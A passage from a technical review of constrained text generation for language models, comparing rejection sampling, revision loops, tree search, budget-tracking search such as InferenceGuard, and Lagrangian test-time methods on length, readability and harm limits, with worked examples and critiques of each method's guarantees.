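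Feedback worked less well on general questions. With token limits, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers within ten tokens of the target rose from 9.4% to 37.1%, but the average error didn't fall, so the remaining misses must have been larger. The quality score dropped from 7.83 to 6.78. Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on its own answers with the counts inserted. The fine-tuning raised the share within ten tokens to 47.9% and the quality score to 8.01.

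### Revising a failed draft

Rejection sampling discards a failed draft even if it is only three words too long. A revision loop keeps the draft, measures it and prompts the model to change it. Its outputs no longer follow the gold distribution, since the loop can produce texts that the model would rarely write in one attempt.

*A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026) tested such a loop on reading passages. The user chose a length and one of five difficulty levels, each a range of US school grades. Code calculated each passage's grade by averaging the results of four readability formulas, which depend on features such as sentence and word length.

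Without the loop, three commercial models wrote passages in the requested difficulty range only 21.1% to 31.6% of the time. They came closer on length, with average errors of 7% to 12%, although the program could ask for another draft if the length was wrong. Passages for the two easiest levels were about two to three grades too easy, and those for the two hardest were about nine to twelve grades too hard.

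The loop started from an existing passage. In each round, code determined whether the model should replace words, change sentence structure or do both. It accepted an edit only if the edit kept enough of the source content and brought the passage into the range or closer to its center. Within five rounds, 92.5% to 98.8% of passages reached the range, with an average of fewer than two rounds. Two of the three models were also in the first test. GPT-5 mini scored 31.6% in that test and 92.5% with the loop, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored 21.1% and 98.8%.

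Zhou and colleagues didn't compare the loop with simple resampling. At a pass rate of 31.6%, six independent drafts would include at least one success about 90% of the time. But resampling would probably do worse than this at the hardest levels, where a typical draft was many grades off. Revision has an advantage there because the program can use the measurement to decide which way to change the text.

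The reported success rates cover only difficulty. The loop's acceptance rule didn't include length, so an edit could fix the difficulty but push the passage over a word limit. A developer enforcing both limits would have to check both after every edit. Some passages still failed after five rounds, so a strict guarantee would again need a refusal or a fallback. Each accepted passage took between about 8,800 and 19,600 tokens, depending on the model.

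### Searching over revisions

When a summary has to meet several requirements, revising it to meet one can make it fail another. For example, cutting words may remove a required name, and restoring the name may make the summary too long. The order of revisions can therefore matter.

*Adaptive Planning for Multi-Attribute Controllable Summarization with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Ryu, Do and colleagues, 2025) presents PACO, a method that searches over different orders of fixing a summary's properties, such as length, topic or the share of words copied from the source. PACO builds a tree in which each node is a complete summary and each branch is a request to fix one property. It favors branches that have led to good summaries, but gives a bonus to those it has seldom tried. After eight rounds of search, it returns the best summary anywhere in the tree.

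On meeting transcripts, PACO reduced the average length error from 15.7 words to 7.6 for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 55.7 to 18.0 for a 1-billion-parameter model. More than half of the larger model's improvement came from extra attempts. With the same number of generations, revising properties in random order and repeatedly asking for all the properties at once each reduced the error to 11.2 words. PACO's summaries overlapped with the reference summaries as much as those produced without it, but each took 196 seconds instead of 23.

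The best summary in the tree may still break a limit, because PACO averages the errors in length, copying and the share of named entities. A small error in one can offset a large error in another. For example, a summary with errors of 10 in length, 1 in copying and 1 in named entities averages 4. It beats a summary with errors of 0, 6 and 7, which averages about 4.3 but has exactly the right length. A developer with a hard word limit could discard every summary that exceeds it before choosing the best of the rest.

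### What passing drafts leave out

Even rejection sampling, which preserves the relative odds of passing texts, can change what a typical answer contains. Suppose 60% of a model's drafts include an important caveat. Because the caveat takes up space, only 5% of drafts with it meet the word limit, compared with 20% of drafts without it. Then 11% of all drafts pass, and only 27% of those include the caveat.

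Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan measured a similar loss when models were given a word limit. They compared answers to 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, with a list of up to seven main arguments on each side. The share of these arguments asserted in the answers fell as the limit tightened, and even at 1,000 words no model averaged more than 58.4%. In every model, the arguments that remained in short answers leaned libertarian on social questions and left on economic ones.

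A revision loop encourages deletion more directly, because removing a long name or a difficult number easily lowers a readability score. To guard against this, Zhou and colleagues score each passage on the share of the source's named entities, numbers and keywords it keeps, weighted 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. Accepted passages averaged 0.92 to 0.93. The basic minimum was 0.72, which a passage could reach after losing four-fifths of its numbers if it kept every named entity and keyword, although some edits had to score at least 0.85.

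The score also can't detect a changed fact. Zhou and colleagues point out that an edit could turn "increased by 20 percent" into "decreased by 20 percent" without changing any name or number. They suggest adding a check for factual consistency.

Each additional check lowers the pass rate. In the caveat example, 11% of drafts meet the word limit, so rejection sampling needs about nine tries on average. If the program also requires the caveat, only 3% pass, and the average rises to 33.

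## Search that tracks the remaining cost budget

Rejection sampling measures a text only after the model has finished it. If the cost builds up as the text grows, a program can instead track how much of the threshold is left and drop a continuation as soon as its cost exceeds that amount.

Suppose the threshold is 10 and the first three sentences of a text cost 4, 3 and 2. The remaining budget after each sentence is 6, 3 and 1. If the third sentence cost 5 instead, the remaining budget would be −2, so the program would reject that sentence and try another.

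### State augmentation

Adding the remainder to the information on which a policy bases its choices is called *state augmentation*. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, adapted the idea from control theory to reinforcement learning. Without discounting, the remainder z follows the rule

z₀ = d, zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ

where d is the threshold and cₜ the cost of step t. Steps earn their usual reward while z is zero or more. Once z is negative, each step receives a large penalty instead.

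State augmentation replaces an average constraint with a per-output one. Suppose a policy writes two texts equally often, with total costs of 4 and 14. Their average is 9, which meets an average limit of 10. With a per-output limit, each text starts with its own budget of 10, and the second can't use the 6 left over from the first. The second text therefore ends with a remaining budget of −4 and incurs the penalty. If the penalty is infinite, any chance of exceeding the budget makes a policy's expected score infinitely bad. The best policy therefore never exceeds the budget, as long as some policy has a finite expected score.

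Sootla and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, including a double pendulum that the policy had to balance. Methods that limit the average cost exceeded the limit from some starting positions and offset this by staying well under it from others. When they kept the penalty but hid the remaining budget from the policy, it became too cautious and left much of the budget unused.

In text generation, the remaining budget adds little new information, because the state already contains every earlier word and a program can recompute their cost. But the starting budget can't be worked out from the words alone, so a policy that receives the remaining budget as an input can work with different starting budgets. Policies trained on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 kept to budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than policies trained only on a budget of 60.

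In practice, training needs a finite penalty. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of pendulum runs that exceeded the cost budget, but the number rose again at penalties of 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems. In a harder navigation task, a few runs exceeded the budget even with the method's usual settings.

### Why costs must be nonnegative

If no cost is negative, the remainder never rises, so the program can discard a text as soon as the remainder drops below zero. Negative costs make this unreliable. With a budget of 10 and sentence costs of 4, 3, 5 and −4, the remainder would be 6, 3, −2 and then 2. The program would discard the text after the third sentence, even though the total of 8 is within the budget. Checking only at the end would avoid this mistake, but it would also let a very safe final sentence make up for a harmful earlier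 one.

Some costs must be redefined before the search can track them against a budget. For example, if a developer requires a question-answering score of at least 0.8 and defines the cost as minus the score, the budget is −0.8 before the first word. The developer can instead define the cost as the shortfall, 1 − score, which is never negative, and set the budget to 0.2. However, the program can subtract the shortfall only at the last token. Until then the remaining budget stays at 0.2 however poor the answer is, so the search needs a prediction of the final cost.

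### How InferenceGuard searches

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes InferenceGuard, which applies state augmentation to a language model without changing its weights. The state consists of the text so far and the remaining budget, and predicted harm reduces the budget. A reward model scores the completed response, but a large penalty replaces the reward if the response has exhausted its budget.

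The penalty for exceeding the budget can be finite here, because the only randomness comes from the choice of tokens. If the penalty is worse than the lowest reward any response can get, the best-scoring response is within budget whenever a within-budget response exists.

Ji and colleagues train a *critic*, a network with about 0.7 billion parameters, to judge unfinished responses. It takes as input the activations that the language model has already computed, so it can be much smaller than that model. One output estimates the probability that the finished response will have some budget left, and the other estimates the response's reward. For training, the language model writes five responses to each prompt, and the cost and reward models score them. Because the critic predicts safety and reward separately, a developer can change the penalty without retraining the critic.

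The search is a form of *beam search*, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most promising. In the main tests, InferenceGuard sampled 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, kept the best 32, and extended those in the next round. Four rounds gave a response of up to 128 tokens.

A partial response's score is its predicted reward if the critic's estimate of its chance of finishing within budget is above 50%, and the penalty otherwise. Suppose three partial responses have estimated chances of 90%, 60% and 40%, and predicted rewards of 5, 7 and 9. The third gets the penalty despite having the highest predicted reward. The second ranks above the first because its predicted reward is higher, and how far a chance is above 50% doesn't affect the score. If the cost model can score partial text, the program can also penalize a response as soon as its measured budget runs out.

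If all 128 continuations fail, the program records which tokens they used at each position, makes those tokens very unlikely there, and samples again. For example, if every failed response began with "To" or "You", the next batch will very likely begin with other words. The tested version sampled at most two batches per round and carried on with the second even if it also failed.

### What the almost-sure theorem requires

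The theorem concerns the augmented problem with an infinite penalty. If an optimal policy exists and has a finite expected score, it keeps responses within budget with probability one and achieves the highest reward of any policy that does so. The proof is the argument above that any chance of exceeding the budget would make the expected score infinitely bad.

The theorem applies only if every prompt has a possible response within budget, because the score is finite only when the policy can find one. It also requires bounded task scores and some continuity in how scores and states change. A related theorem allows the policy to use the model's activations instead of the text, but proves it optimal only among policies that depend on the text through those activations.

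As with any threshold, the guarantee covers only the cost model's scores.

### Safety, reward and running time

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on Alpaca-7B and the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. They used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, costs from Safe RLHF's cost model and a budget of 10 per response. In the table, "penalty" means the search subtracts five times the cost, and "budget" means it penalizes only responses that exceed the budget.

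| Model and method | Within budget (%) | Average cost | Average reward | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, ordinary generation | 29.47 | 1.33 | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca, best-of-500, penalty | 52.17 | −1.27 | 6.04 | 145 |
| Alpaca, best-of-500, budget | 65.74 | 0.42 | 7.78 | 145 |
| Alpaca, beam search, penalty | 50.19 | −1.02 | 6.58 | 32 |
| Alpaca, beam search, budget | 58.89 | 0.64 | 8.29 | 39 |
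| Alpaca, InferenceGuard without critic | 88.14 | −0.63 | 7.08 | 65 |
| Alpaca, InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04 | −1.01 | 6.81 | 71 |
| Beaver, ordinary generation | 75.89 | −2.89 | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Beaver, beam search, penalty | 87.35 | −4.21 | 8.63 | 64 |
| Beaver, beam search, budget | 97.36 | −2.94 | 10.31 | 39 |
| Beaver, InferenceGuard without critic | 99.7 | −2.96 | 10.26 | 39 |
| Beaver, InferenceGuard with critic | 100 | −2.94 | 10.27 | 39 |

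The study's "Lagrangian" methods are fixed penalties, because their weight never changes in response to violations. The results therefore don't show how a multiplier adjusted at test time would compare.

On Alpaca, best-of-500 had a much lower average cost with the penalty than with the budget rule, but fewer responses were within budget. A linear penalty favors lower cost even in responses that are already within budget, even when this lowers reward, while the budget rule gives no credit for these further reductions.

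Most of InferenceGuard's advantage on Alpaca seems to come from resampling. Beam search with the budget rule and the same number of beams kept 58.89% of responses within budget. Adding the resampling rule raised this to 88.14%, and adding the critic raised it another 3 points. With both additions, the average reward fell from 8.29 to 6.81.

Excluding tokens can also make the writing worse. When a prompt asked how to make someone doubt their own abilities, one InferenceGuard response contained the garbled phrase "no way to make someone else feel about themselves." With the critic, the search also took about 65 times as long as ordinary generation on Alpaca, using V100 GPUs, which are several generations old.

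The researchers also tried the budget rule with ARGS, which uses reward scores to choose one token at a time, but found the rule ineffective. The remaining budget doesn't affect ARGS until it runs out, and by then ARGS can't change the tokens it has already chosen. With a fixed penalty, ARGS kept 75.8% of Alpaca's responses within budget, but its average reward was only 3.21 and most of its responses were very short.

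The negative averages in the table mean that the cost model's raw scores can be negative. The argument for discarding a text early therefore holds only if the program clips each cost at zero before subtracting it. Otherwise a safe passage would restore some of the budget.

### Why the measured rate was 91.04%

The theorem describes a policy that chooses among all possible responses, but InferenceGuard can choose only from those it samples. Suppose each opening sampled from Alpaca for some prompt has a 1% chance of leading to a response within budget. A batch of 128 will contain no such opening 28% of the time, and two independent batches will both contain none about 8% of the time. The resampling rule makes the second batch different from the first, which can help, but it can't guarantee a safe opening.

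The critic adds its own errors. It learned from responses the language model wrote unaided, so it predicts how the model would normally continue rather than what the search could still find. It may reject an opening that a later block could have made safe. It may also fill the beam with responses that each have a 51% chance of staying within budget, all of which later fail.

At the end, the program measures the actual cost of each finished response, so it returns an over-budget response only when every surviving response is over budget. Returning a fixed refusal in those cases would replace the 9% of Alpaca responses that exceed the budget and keep every output within budget, at least as the cost model measures it.

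Beaver's 100% is easier to explain, because three-quarters of its ordinary responses were already within budget. It still doesn't establish an almost-sure guarantee. Even if all 3,400 test prompts were used, finding no violations would be consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 0.09%, at 95% confidence.

### Token budgets with a known worst case

When the budget is measured in tokens, the program knows exactly how many it has used and can cap the number used in the next step. *BOSS* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this to put a hard limit on the total computation for each question. Its method, Budgeted Online Sampling and Selection, has a model write several solutions to a problem and then, if necessary, compare them. Every token in every prompt and output counts toward the budget, including those in solutions it later discards.

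Before each call to the model, the program checks that

tokens already spent + prompt length + maximum output length ≤ budget

Suppose the program has used 2,900 tokens of its 4,000-token budget, and the next call has a 300-token prompt and an output cap of 1,000 tokens. The total could reach 4,200, so the program does not make the call. The output might have needed only 500 tokens, for a total of 3,700, so this check sometimes leaves usable budget unspent. But it keeps the total for every question within the budget.

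The same check is difficult to use for harm, because a developer rarely knows the highest cost the next sentence could have. Even if the maximum is known, the check might be too strict. If a sentence could cost at most 5, the check would refuse to generate the third sentence in the opening example because only 3 of the budget remained, even though that sentence would have cost 2.

BOSS uses the remaining tokens to decide what to do next. It returns an answer early if enough solutions agree. If they disagree but recent solutions have stopped producing new answers, it switches to comparisons, in which the model reads two solutions and outputs only "A" or "B". Each comparison is capped at four output tokens, so with 1,100 tokens left, one with a 900-token prompt would still fit. If BOSS is still generating solutions when the next one no longer fits, it returns the most common answer so far.

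With Llama 3.1 8B and a 4,000-token budget, BOSS averaged 60.5% accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks, while three other methods scored between 58.6% and 59.1%. All four methods stayed within the budget because they used the same check before each call, so BOSS's higher accuracy comes from its rules for spending the tokens. When Chang and colleagues selected answers from the same set of solutions, choosing the most common answer gave 58.4% accuracy and using BOSS's comparisons gave 60.5%.

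The budget covers computation, so it doesn't ensure that each solution is complete. BOSS stops any solution that reaches 1,024 tokens, and a solution that ends before giving a readable answer doesn't count in the vote.

### Predicting how much text remains

To finish within a limit, a decoder needs some idea of how many more tokens the text will take. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, train a network called LenVM to predict this at every token. If m tokens remain, the network's target is

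v = −(1 − γᵐ)

where γ is a constant slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the target is −0.10 when 10 tokens remain, −0.63 when 100 remain and −0.99 when 500 remain. This keeps every target between −1 and 0, even though outputs range from a few tokens to more than 32,000. Training needs no human labels, because a program can count how many tokens followed each position in a finished text.

During generation, the language model proposes likely next tokens, and LenVM predicts v after each one. For an exact target length, the program picks the token whose prediction best matches the number of tokens still needed. For a maximum, it picks the token with the earliest predicted ending, and for a minimum, the one with the latest. The rule for a maximum doesn't use the limit, so it favors an early ending just as strongly for a 1,000-token limit as for a 32-token one.

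Zhang and colleagues tested this on instructions with targets from 32 to 1,024 tokens. For exact targets, LenVM reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average deviation from 71% to 44%, which is still 88 tokens on a 200-token target. Adding LenVM to a method that revises the text over eight rounds reduced that method's deviation from 14% to 6%.

Results for maximum lengths were mixed. On a compliance scale from 0 to 100, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score fell from 98.5 to 96.1, while the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct's score rose from 87.0 to 99.4. The researchers call the method hard-constraint decoding, but these rules do not guarantee that an output stays within the maximum length.

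Converting a prediction back into a number of tokens can also be misleading. Suppose half of the possible continuations have 10 tokens and the other half have 500. With γ = 0.99, the average v is about −0.54, which corresponds to 78 remaining tokens, but the true average is 255. If the budget had 100 tokens left, a program that relied on the converted prediction would classify the text as fitting, even though half of the continuations would exceed the budget by 400 tokens.

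### Cutting text off and finishing in time

Stopping generation at the limit enforces a maximum length on any model, but a math solution cut off halfway usually never reaches an answer. Zhang and colleagues compared this cutoff with LenVM on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. At an average length of about 200 tokens, the model answered 63% of problems correctly with LenVM and 6% with the cutoff, counting unfinished solutions as wrong.

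For this test, LenVM changed the probabilities of the next token gradually instead of always picking the token with the earliest predicted ending. It multiplied each token's original probability p by a factor that depends on v:

new probability ∝ p · exp(b·v), with b > 0

If two tokens are equally likely and have values of −0.6 and −0.5, setting b to 10 gives them probabilities of 27% and 73%. A larger b favors shorter text more strongly. The paper gives b a negative sign, but that would favor longer text when values are between −1 and 0.

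The language model's weights stayed the same, so it could already write shorter correct solutions, and the new probabilities made them more common. The guidance also slowed generation, which took 1.9 times as long as usual even when the program skipped LenVM at steps where the language model was confident of the next token.

Even when the two methods produce the same average length, only a cutoff limits every output. LenVM makes shorter outputs more likely but may still produce some very long ones. A developer can use both, using LenVM to help the model finish early and a cutoff to stop outputs that still run too long. The share of outputs that reach the cutoff is then how often the limit leaves the user with an incomplete answer.

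A cutoff can also enforce a budget on harm if costs are nonnegative and the program can measure them as the text grows. In the opening example, the program could return the first two sentences and leave 3 of the budget unused.

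## Lagrange multipliers applied at test time

Lagrange multipliers can also work without retraining the model, although the tests of InferenceGuard didn't include any methods that do this. A program can optimize the words of a single text, raising the multiplier λ while that text exceeds its threshold. It can also generate several candidates and use λ to choose among them.

### Optimizing one text with MuCoCO

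Kumar, Malmi and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints*, introduced MuCoCO, which leaves the language model's weights alone and optimizes the output directly. For an input x, it looks for the text y that does the following:

minimize −log P(y | x) subject to fᵢ(y) ≤ εᵢ for every i

Here P is the language model's probability, and each fᵢ is a cost with threshold εᵢ. The constraints apply to each output separately, and each text has its own multipliers.

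Gradient descent needs quantities that can change by small amounts, but each position in a text holds a single token. MuCoCO therefore gives each position a probability for every token in the vocabulary, starting with all of them equal. At each of 100 steps, it multiplies each probability by exp(−50g), where g is the gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to that probability, and rescales the results to sum to one, so tokens with higher gradients lose probability to those with lower ones.

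The multipliers follow the usual update at the same steps, with a step size of 2. The penalty weight is λ plus the current excess, to reduce oscillation. With λ = 2, a text 0.5 over the threshold has a weight of 2.5, and one 0.5 under it has a weight of 1.5.

In early experiments, the text quickly met the constraints but read badly. Kumar and colleagues therefore start with loose thresholds and tighten them. For example, one constraint limits −log p, where p is a classifier's probability that the text is formal. The threshold starts at 10, which allows a p as low as about 0.005%. Between steps 40 and 80, it falls steadily to 0.69, which requires a p of at least 50%. This lets the model form a fluent sentence before the constraint starts to change it.

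At the end, MuCoCO takes the most probable token at each position. It has to fix the length in advance, so it tries 11 lengths around the length of the model's ordinary output and returns the most probable text that meets every threshold. If no text meets them all, it still returns one that violates at least one constraint.

MuCoCO worked well when a version of GPT-2 rewrote 1,312 informal sentences. Constraints on formality and meaning raised the share of rewrites that a separate classifier rated formal from 78% to 92%. The share rated fluent rose from 91% to 93%.

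The method did much worse on 1,360 French subtitles whose ordinary English translations were informal. A formality constraint made only 30% of the translations formal, and adding a constraint on meaning reduced this to 23%. The evaluation used a different classifier from the constraint, so some translations counted as failures may have satisfied the constraint. The method took about 90 minutes for 1,200 sentences, compared with two to five minutes for ordinary decoding.

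### Misleading gradients and conversion to words

A gradient predicts the effect of a small change in a token's probability, but the text changes only when a different token becomes the most probable. MuCoCO computes its costs on the currently most probable tokens and applies the resulting gradients to the probabilities. The new token may affect the cost quite differently from what the gradient predicted. Following gradients can also produce strings that a classifier scores as formal or harmless but that no person would write.

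Computing the costs on the probabilities avoids the jump during optimization, but the jump then occurs when the probabilities are converted into words. Suppose a text must contain the word "hand", and three positions each give it a probability of 40% and some other word 60%. The expected number of mentions is 1.2, so a requirement of at least one appears to be met. But taking the most probable word at each position produces a text without "hand".

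MuCoLA, introduced in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022), optimizes embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. Embeddings take much less memory than a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After every step, MuCoLA replaces each embedding with that of the nearest real token. Without this replacement, most of the solutions that scored well were garbled text.

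MuCoLA also adds random noise to each gradient step, a procedure called *Langevin dynamics*, so it can produce many different texts for one prompt. The steps lower the quantity

E(y) = −log P(y | x) + Σᵢ λᵢ(fᵢ(y) − εᵢ)

Once the text meets every threshold, the multipliers fall toward zero and only −log P remains. Kumar and colleagues therefore describe the outputs as samples from the language model. That description fits the outputs of rejection sampling better, because MuCoLA changes its multipliers during the run and stops after at most 250 steps.

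In one test, MuCoLA used GPT-2 Large to generate 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The constraint required a classifier's probability of toxicity to be below 1%. Perspective API, a separate toxicity scorer, rated at least one continuation toxic for 8.8% of prompts, compared with 52.0% without constraints. With 25 continuations per prompt, this means at least 0.35% of all constrained continuations were toxic by this measure. Average perplexity, which measures how unlikely another language model finds the text, rose from 25.5 without constraints to 29.9 with them.

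*COLD Decoding* (Constrained Decoding with Langevin Dynamics; Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) takes similar noisy steps but has no thresholds. It gives each text a weighted sum of scores for qualities such as fluency and keyword overlap, and samples texts with high sums more often. The weights are chosen on development data and then fixed, so a gain in fluency can outweigh a missing keyword.

COLD converts its optimized sequence to words one token at a time. The language model lists the most likely next tokens given the words already chosen, and COLD picks the one that scores highest in the optimized sequence. This keeps the text fluent, but the list may omit a word that a constraint requires, so Qin and colleagues add the required words to the list for keyword tasks.

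Both methods were tested on writing sentences that contained four or five given words. Reported coverage was 99.7% for MuCoLA and 94.5% for COLD, but Kumar and colleagues define coverage as the share of sentences that contain every required word, while Qin and colleagues define it as the average share of required words present. Under the second definition, 94.5% coverage would mean that 22% of sentences were incomplete if each had four required words and none lacked more than one. Human raters scored fluency at 2.29 out of 3 for MuCoLA, 2.07 for COLD and 2.53 for NeuroLogic, a search method designed for keywords.

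MuCoLA had trouble with longer texts and conflicting constraints. Its 50-token outputs often ended in repetition, because language models can assign repeated phrases a high probability. When it had to write a positive continuation containing a word typical of negative ones, or the reverse, it failed about 90% of the time. It was also 15 to 20 times slower than ordinary generation.

### Projecting text during denoising

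Diffusion language models refine probabilities for a whole text over many steps. *Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (Cardei, Christopher and colleagues, 2025) uses this to correct violations while the text is forming. After each step, the method looks for the closest set of probabilities whose most likely tokens form a text within the threshold. This correction is called a *projection*.

Let q be the probabilities that the model proposes, q′ the corrected ones, g the cost and τ its threshold. The excess is v = max(0, g − τ), and the program minimizes an augmented Lagrangian:

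KL(q ‖ q′) + λv + (μ/2)v²

The KL term keeps the correction small. After several gradient steps on q′, the program adds μv to λ and increases μ, up to a cap. Suppose that after these steps a text still has a toxicity of 0.60 against a threshold of 0.25, so v is 0.35. With λ = 1 and μ = 2, λ rises to 1.7. The gradient steps use a smooth approximation of the text, but the multiplier update uses the actual tokens, so a violation that appears only when the approximation is converted to tokens still raises λ.

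The toxicity test used 1,000 samples from a 110-million-parameter model, with prompts that were themselves toxic.

| Toxicity threshold | Violations without projection | Violations with projection | Average perplexity with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32.1% | 0% | 61.6 |
| 0.50 | 23.2% | 0% | 59.4 |
| 0.75 | 17.2% | 0% | 54.9 |

Average perplexity was 46.7 without projection, so stricter thresholds made the text less natural by this measure. Another model's coherence score barely changed, but it was only about 20, compared with 57 for the larger Llama 3.2. Cardei and colleagues measured violations with the same classifier they trained to define the constraint. Even by that classifier's standard, zero violations in 1,000 samples is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

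The method also met constraints that a program can check exactly. When a given word had to appear in a set position, such as third from last, projection reduced the violation rate from 97.5% to 0%. Perplexity rose from 21.9 to 26.6, and the coherence score rose from 34.8 to 65.1.

A theorem in the paper bounds how far the text is from the feasible set, but it doesn't guarantee zero violations. At each step, the bound multiplies the distance by 1 − α and adds up to α²G², where α depends on the step size and G limits the size of the gradients. If α stays at 0.1 and G is 1, the bound settles at 0.1 instead of zero. The theorem also requires the feasible set to have a fairly regular shape, which is hard to establish for the set of texts that a classifier labels nontoxic.

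### Ranking candidates with one calibrated λ

Choosing among finished texts requires no gradients or conversion. Chittepu and colleagues do this with Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), which finds λ in advance and then ranks candidates by r − λc. LARA finds λ by minimizing the same dual function as the one-shot training method, but it never changes the model.

Suppose a prompt has three candidate responses.

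| Candidate | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.6 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2.6 | −3 |
| B | 3.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1.6 | 3 |

The program returns A when λ is below 0.5, B between 0.5 and 1.25, and C above that. If the threshold is 0 and calibration gives λ = 0.6, the user receives B, which violates the limit, even though C was available and would have met it. The average cost can still meet the threshold if responses to other prompts score low enough.

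To calibrate λ, Chittepu and colleagues generated 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails. They re-estimated λ on 10,000 random resamples of this data, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the estimates as a cautious value. The table shows their results for choosing the best of 20 responses from Llama 3.2-3B.

| Threshold on average cost | λ | Measured average cost |
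|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | infeasible | – |

The average constraint held at every threshold that the calibration could meet. At a threshold of −4.50, λ was so large that the ranking depended almost entirely on cost. In calibration, −5.00 was infeasible with 20 responses per prompt, but a larger sample might include safer responses.

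The theory describes the best KL-regularized policy, which samples responses at random, whereas best-of-N always returns the highest-scoring response. If the original model is equally likely to write A, B and C, with β = 1 and λ = 0.6 the KL-regularized policy picks A 37% of the time, while best-of-N always picks B. The measured costs are therefore better evidence for LARA than the theorem is. Chittepu and colleagues advise using at least as many candidates as in calibration, because a smaller set can't move as far from the model's usual responses.

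On 1,024 test prompts, LARA balanced helpfulness and harm better than the other test-time methods, as scored by separate reward and cost models, though Safe RLHF did better still. GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same ratings whatever the value of λ. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that it treats helpfulness and harmlessness as a single quality, since its two ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. That is plausible, but λ may also have improved the reward and cost models' scores more than it improved the responses.

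The same λ has also been tried for choosing one token at a time. The average-cost result doesn't hold in this case, because the correct probability of a token depends on every way the text could continue.

### Recomputing multipliers at every token

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, which computes new multipliers for each token instead of calibrating one for all prompts. It maximizes a main reward, such as helpfulness, and sets minimum values for others, such as harmlessness. The name refers to "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough.

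At each step, SITAlign considers ten likely next tokens and samples completions after each one to estimate the finished text's rewards. It then raises the probability of tokens for which the main reward plus λ times the secondary reward is high. Finding the best λ at every token would take too long, so SITAlign approximates the dual function with a quadratic around λ = 0 and solves the quadratic directly. The approximation is likely to be least accurate when a strict threshold requires a large λ.

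The constraint limits an average over the possible next tokens. Suppose harmlessness must be at least −12, and two tokens lead to expected scores of −4 and −20. Choosing each token half the time meets the constraint exactly, but half the texts then continue from the token with an expected score of −20.

The researchers took the threshold of −12 from a test with Zephyr-7B, in which GPT-4 judged about 90% of responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. A response that meets it can therefore still be harmful.

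SITAlign was tested on three pairs of goals, each with a different 7-billion-parameter model. Zephyr-7B was tested for helpfulness and harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF, MPT-7B-Chat for helpfulness and humor on a set of Anthropic dialogues, and Minotaur-7B for the quality and faithfulness of its summaries. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with the original model's. On PKU-SafeRLHF, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of MOD, which combines the goals with fixed weights. MOD did better on the secondary goals.

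SITAlign met its secondary requirement in the sense that its responses won or tied at least 50% of these comparisons. This standard is relative and applies to the test set as a whole, and *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* doesn't report how many responses fell below −12.

### Capping the risk of a mixture

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, set a separate risk limit for each prompt, but the limit applies to a random mixture of candidates. Their method adds a safe fallback, such as a refusal, to the candidates. It then measures each candidate's helpfulness hᵢ and risk sᵢ relative to the fallback and chooses probabilities pᵢ that do the following:

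maximize Σᵢ pᵢhᵢ subject to Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ ≤ T

This is a *linear program*, which standard software can solve quickly. The fallback has zero helpfulness and zero risk, so the problem is feasible whenever the cap T is zero or more. The method doesn't need access to the weights of the model that wrote the candidates.

Suppose the cap T is 0.5, candidate A has a helpfulness of 4 and a risk of 2, and candidate B has a helpfulness of 1 and a risk of 0.2. The best mixture uses A one time in six and B the rest of the time, which gives an average risk of 0.5 and an average helpfulness of 1.5. But one user in six receives A, whose risk is four times the cap. With the matching multiplier of 5/3, A and B both score 2/3, so ranking by score would leave a tie, which the linear program resolves by setting the proportions.

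For a predictable system, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh suggest always returning the candidate with the highest probability. This can violate even the average limit. If T is 1.5 in the example, the best mixture picks A 72% of the time, so the predictable version always returns A, whose risk of 2 is above T.

The best mixture often lies exactly at the cap, since allowing more risk usually increases helpfulness. Small errors in the scores can then change the choice. For example, if two candidates both have a risk of 0.5 and helpfulness scores of 2.00 and 2.01, changing one score by 0.02 can reverse the decision. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also state that a tiny change can make the old mixture infeasible and send the program to the fallback. Solving the linear program again would usually avoid this. If the only useful candidate's risk rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the new solution still gives it a probability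 of 98%.

To make the choice less sensitive, they also use a version with a smooth penalty that rises steeply around the cap. This version has no hard limit, because a large enough gain in helpfulness can outweigh the penalty. The smooth penalty is always positive, so the optimization always sets the multiplier to its maximum, which was 10 in most experiments, and the method reduces to a fixed nonlinear penalty.

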